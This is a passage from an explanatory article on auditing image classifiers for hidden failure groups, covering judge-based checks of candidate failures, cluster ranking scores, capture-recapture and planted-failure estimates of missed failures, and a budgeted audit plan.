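| The input is invalid, or the judge can't decide | 3,065 | 2.1% |
| The model gave a correct answer in other words | 2,053 | 1.4% |

The check removed almost a fifth of the candidates, so counting every changed answer as a failure would have overstated the failures by 22%. People who labeled samples of the judge's decisions agreed with 89–95% of the failures it confirmed, depending on the task and the type of failure, and with 85–95% of its rejections. The judge therefore let some false failures through and discarded some real ones.

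The share of false candidates varied by task. When the tool rewrote only the text, the judge confirmed 77% of the candidates on a task that asks whether a statement about two images is true, compared with 83–87% on the other two tasks. Duan and colleagues explain that these statements often depend on a number or a word such as "all", and a rewrite that changes one of those changes the correct answer. An audit that skipped the check might report a counting failure that its own rewrites had partly caused. Clustering wouldn't remove these false errors, because errors with a common cause can form a coherent group.

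An audit on existing photographs has the same problem on a smaller scale when the labels are wrong, so the engineer should check a sample of the errors before clustering them.

### Reading the most promising groups first

A reader working at the pace of Johnson and colleagues' participants needs about 2.5 to 4.6 minutes per group. Three readers would need three to six hours in total for 25 groups, or about one to two hours for the best ten.

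Konforti and colleagues choose those groups with a score between 0 and 1:

score = (1 − e^(−*N*/τ)) × ½ × [*A* + (1 + *C*)/2]

*A* measures how much the wrong predictions agree. It is 1 if the model gives every image in the group the same wrong label and 0 if its predictions spread evenly over all the labels. *C* is the average cosine similarity between the members and the group's centre, so it is high for a compact group. The factor in front lowers the score of small groups. In it, *N* is the group's size and τ sets the strength of the penalty.

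With τ = 20, a group in which all the errors agree (*A* = 1) and the images are similar (*C* = 0.8) scores 0.90 if it has 60 images and 0.25 if it has six. A looser group of 60, with *A* = 0.5 and *C* = 0.4, scores 0.57, so it ranks above the group of six.

The penalty is reasonable because six similar errors may be a coincidence. But an engineer who reads only the top of the list will miss the rare failures at the bottom. Reading two or three low-ranked groups at random is a quick way to check for them. The score also uses only errors, so a high rank doesn't show that the model does worse on such images. Showing that requires the test on new images, which a computer can run before anyone reads a group if the images already have labels.

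### Estimating what remains from the overlap of two auditors

Ecologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method is called *capture-recapture*, and it seems to suit an audit with two auditors, A and B.

Suppose A finds *n*₁ real failures, B finds *n*₂, and *m* of them are the same. B has then found a share *m*/*n*₁ of A's failures. If B finds the same share of all failures, the total number is

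*N* = *n*₂ / (*m*/*n*₁) = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

A large overlap means that B finds most of what exists, so little is left. A small overlap means that much is left.

Now suppose that a model has 100 failures, of which the auditors can describe 60. Two independent auditors each find half of those 60, so *n*₁ = *n*₂ = 30 and *m* = 15. The estimate is 30 × 30 / 15 = 60 failures. Together the auditors have found 45, so the estimate implies that 15 are left, but 55 are. The estimate is too low because B found half of A's failures, all of which B could describe, but only 30% of all 100.

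The usual formula gives a standard error of about 8, so the 95% interval runs from about 45 to 75 and excludes the true number. Adding auditors with the same limits would narrow the interval without correcting the estimate.

Overlap also misleads when the auditors find the same easy failures, because the estimate comes out too low. The results from Tu and colleagues imply that a typical pair of their models had about six known issues in common, which gives an estimate of 18 or 19 issues, while the experts had listed 24. Missed matches between the two lists raise the estimate. If the engineer in the example failed to notice that five of the 15 shared findings described the same failures, *m* would be 10 and the estimate would be 90, which happens to be closer to the true number.

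Clustering could correct the estimate if it were equally likely to find every failure. If it found 30 of the 100 regardless of whether anyone could describe them, it would share about nine with auditor A, and the estimate would be 30 × 30 / 9 = 100. But clustering favours failures that its embedding separates well, and if A also finds those more easily, the estimate will again be too low. A high capture-recapture estimate therefore suggests that the auditors have missed many failures, but a low one doesn't rule this out.

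### Planting known failures

An engineer can instead plant failures and count how many the audit finds. If it finds 14 of 20 planted failures, its detection rate is 70%. If it also finds 21 real failures, the estimated number of real failures is 21 / 0.7 = 30, so about nine remain unfound. With only 20 planted failures, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 48% to 86%, so the number of real failures could be from about 25 to 44. Even an audit that finds all 20 could be missing up to 14% of similar failures.

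Planting doesn't always require training a new model. The engineer can choose a subset of images and replace some correct predictions with wrong ones in a copy of the records, much as Eyuboglu and colleagues simulated classifiers for Domino's tests. This works for audits that use only predictions. GEORGE and Spotlight use the model's activations, which editing the records doesn't change, so testing them requires training a model that really fails.

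The estimate assumes that the plants are as hard to find as the real failures. Suppose the audit finds nine of the ten plants that are easy to describe and five of the ten that are hard to describe. The estimated total from the 21 findings would be about 23 if all the real failures were easy to describe, and 42 if all were hard. Since nobody knows the mix, the engineer should report the two detection rates separately instead of averaging them.

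### Counting the errors that no finding explains

To see what remains, one can also draw a random sample of the model's errors and check which ones the confirmed findings explain. This requires no assumption about how the auditors work, because the sample includes errors that none of them grouped or described.

A finding doesn't explain every error that fits it, though. Suppose snow appears in 30% of the errors and 20% of the correct predictions, so 70% of the errors and 80% of the correct predictions have no snow. If the model did as well in snow as elsewhere, errors with snow would still be about 0.7 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 17.5% of all current errors. Only the remaining 12.5% (30% − 17.5%) are due to whatever makes snow difficult. Counting all 30% as explained would make the audit look more complete than it is.

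The unexplained share of errors is an upper limit on the share that missed slices could account for, since many errors are isolated mistakes with no common cause. Reading the unexplained errors together may reveal a theme, if someone recognises which errors belong together. In a sample of 90 errors, a slice that causes 5% of all errors has a 94% chance of appearing at least twice, while one that causes 1% has only a 23% chance. A random sample is therefore much better at revealing slices that cause many errors than rare ones, however severe the rare errors are.

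### One audit on a fixed budget

Suppose an engineer has 6,000 labeled photographs, and a classifier gets 1,800 of them wrong. The budget is eight hours of people's time and $200 for model calls. The engineer uses half of the photographs to look for failures and keeps the other half for testing those failures. In the table, the reading time for step 4 comes from Johnson and colleagues' study. The other times and all the results are invented.

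| Step | People's time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the labels of 100 random errors | 100 minutes | Ten labels are wrong, which leaves 90 errors |
| 2. Run one language-first auditor and measure accuracy for each of its 40 phrases | 40 minutes | Six confirmed failures |
| 3. Form 25 clusters and test them on the other photographs | None | Seven groups pass, three of which match confirmed phrases |
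| 4. Have three people describe the other four groups | Up to 55 minutes | Eight different descriptions |
| 5. Look at up to 80 photographs for each description | 55 minutes | Three groups get a confirmed description, and one stays unnamed |
| 6. Mark which of the 90 errors the findings explain | 45 minutes | 50 errors remain unexplained |
| 7. Plant 20 failures in a copy of the predictions and repeat steps 2 and 3 | 90 minutes | Separate detection rates for plants that are easy and hard to describe |

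This takes just under six and a half hours. SemSlicer's mid-priced versions cost about $1.70 to test a phrase on texts. If testing one on photographs costs the same, steps 2 and 7 together cost about $140, which leaves $60 for captions.

The engineer keeps the unnamed group as a finding because its error rate was high on new photographs. Checking for faulty labels comes first because they would distort every later step. Clustering comes before a second captioner because it doesn't rely on captions and takes no one's time until its groups have passed a test. People read groups late because reading is slow, and by then the tests have removed most of the harmless ones. This order is based on how much work each check takes, since the experiments described so far don't show which check finds the most new failures.

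The results of steps 6 and 7 determine how to spend the last hour and a half:

- If the audit missed plants that are easy to describe, a captioner from another family is the natural next purchase.
- If it missed mostly plants that are hard to describe, the engineer should cluster again with a different embedding, such as DINOv3.
- If several of the 50 unexplained errors look alike, the engineer should collect more photographs like them and test the group.

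The engineer can reasonably stop if the audit found most plants of both kinds, the unexplained errors have no visible theme and the latest check added nothing new. Rare failures may still remain, which is probably acceptable in a photo-sorting app. It isn't acceptable in a car that has to recognise pedestrians, so there the engineer should keep deliberately searching for dangerous situations, even those that cause very few of the errors.

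### What would change the order

Which check to run first depends mostly on the type of data. On chest X-rays, a general captioner may produce nonsense, so error clustering and inspection by a radiologist should come first. For a language model or a written benchmark, several auditors from different families are a better early choice, as the audit by Tu and colleagues suggests.

The order of the checks also depends on the purpose of the audit. If a company must decide this week where to launch a product, a language-first audit should come first because it provides descriptions soonest. If the engineer plans to retrain the model on the failing groups, clustering can go first. If people already suspect a particular weakness, a direct question about it should come before any open-ended search.

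Finally, with 100 errors instead of 1,800, clustering has little data to group, and one person can read all the errors in an hour or two. That person should still test every pattern they find on new images.
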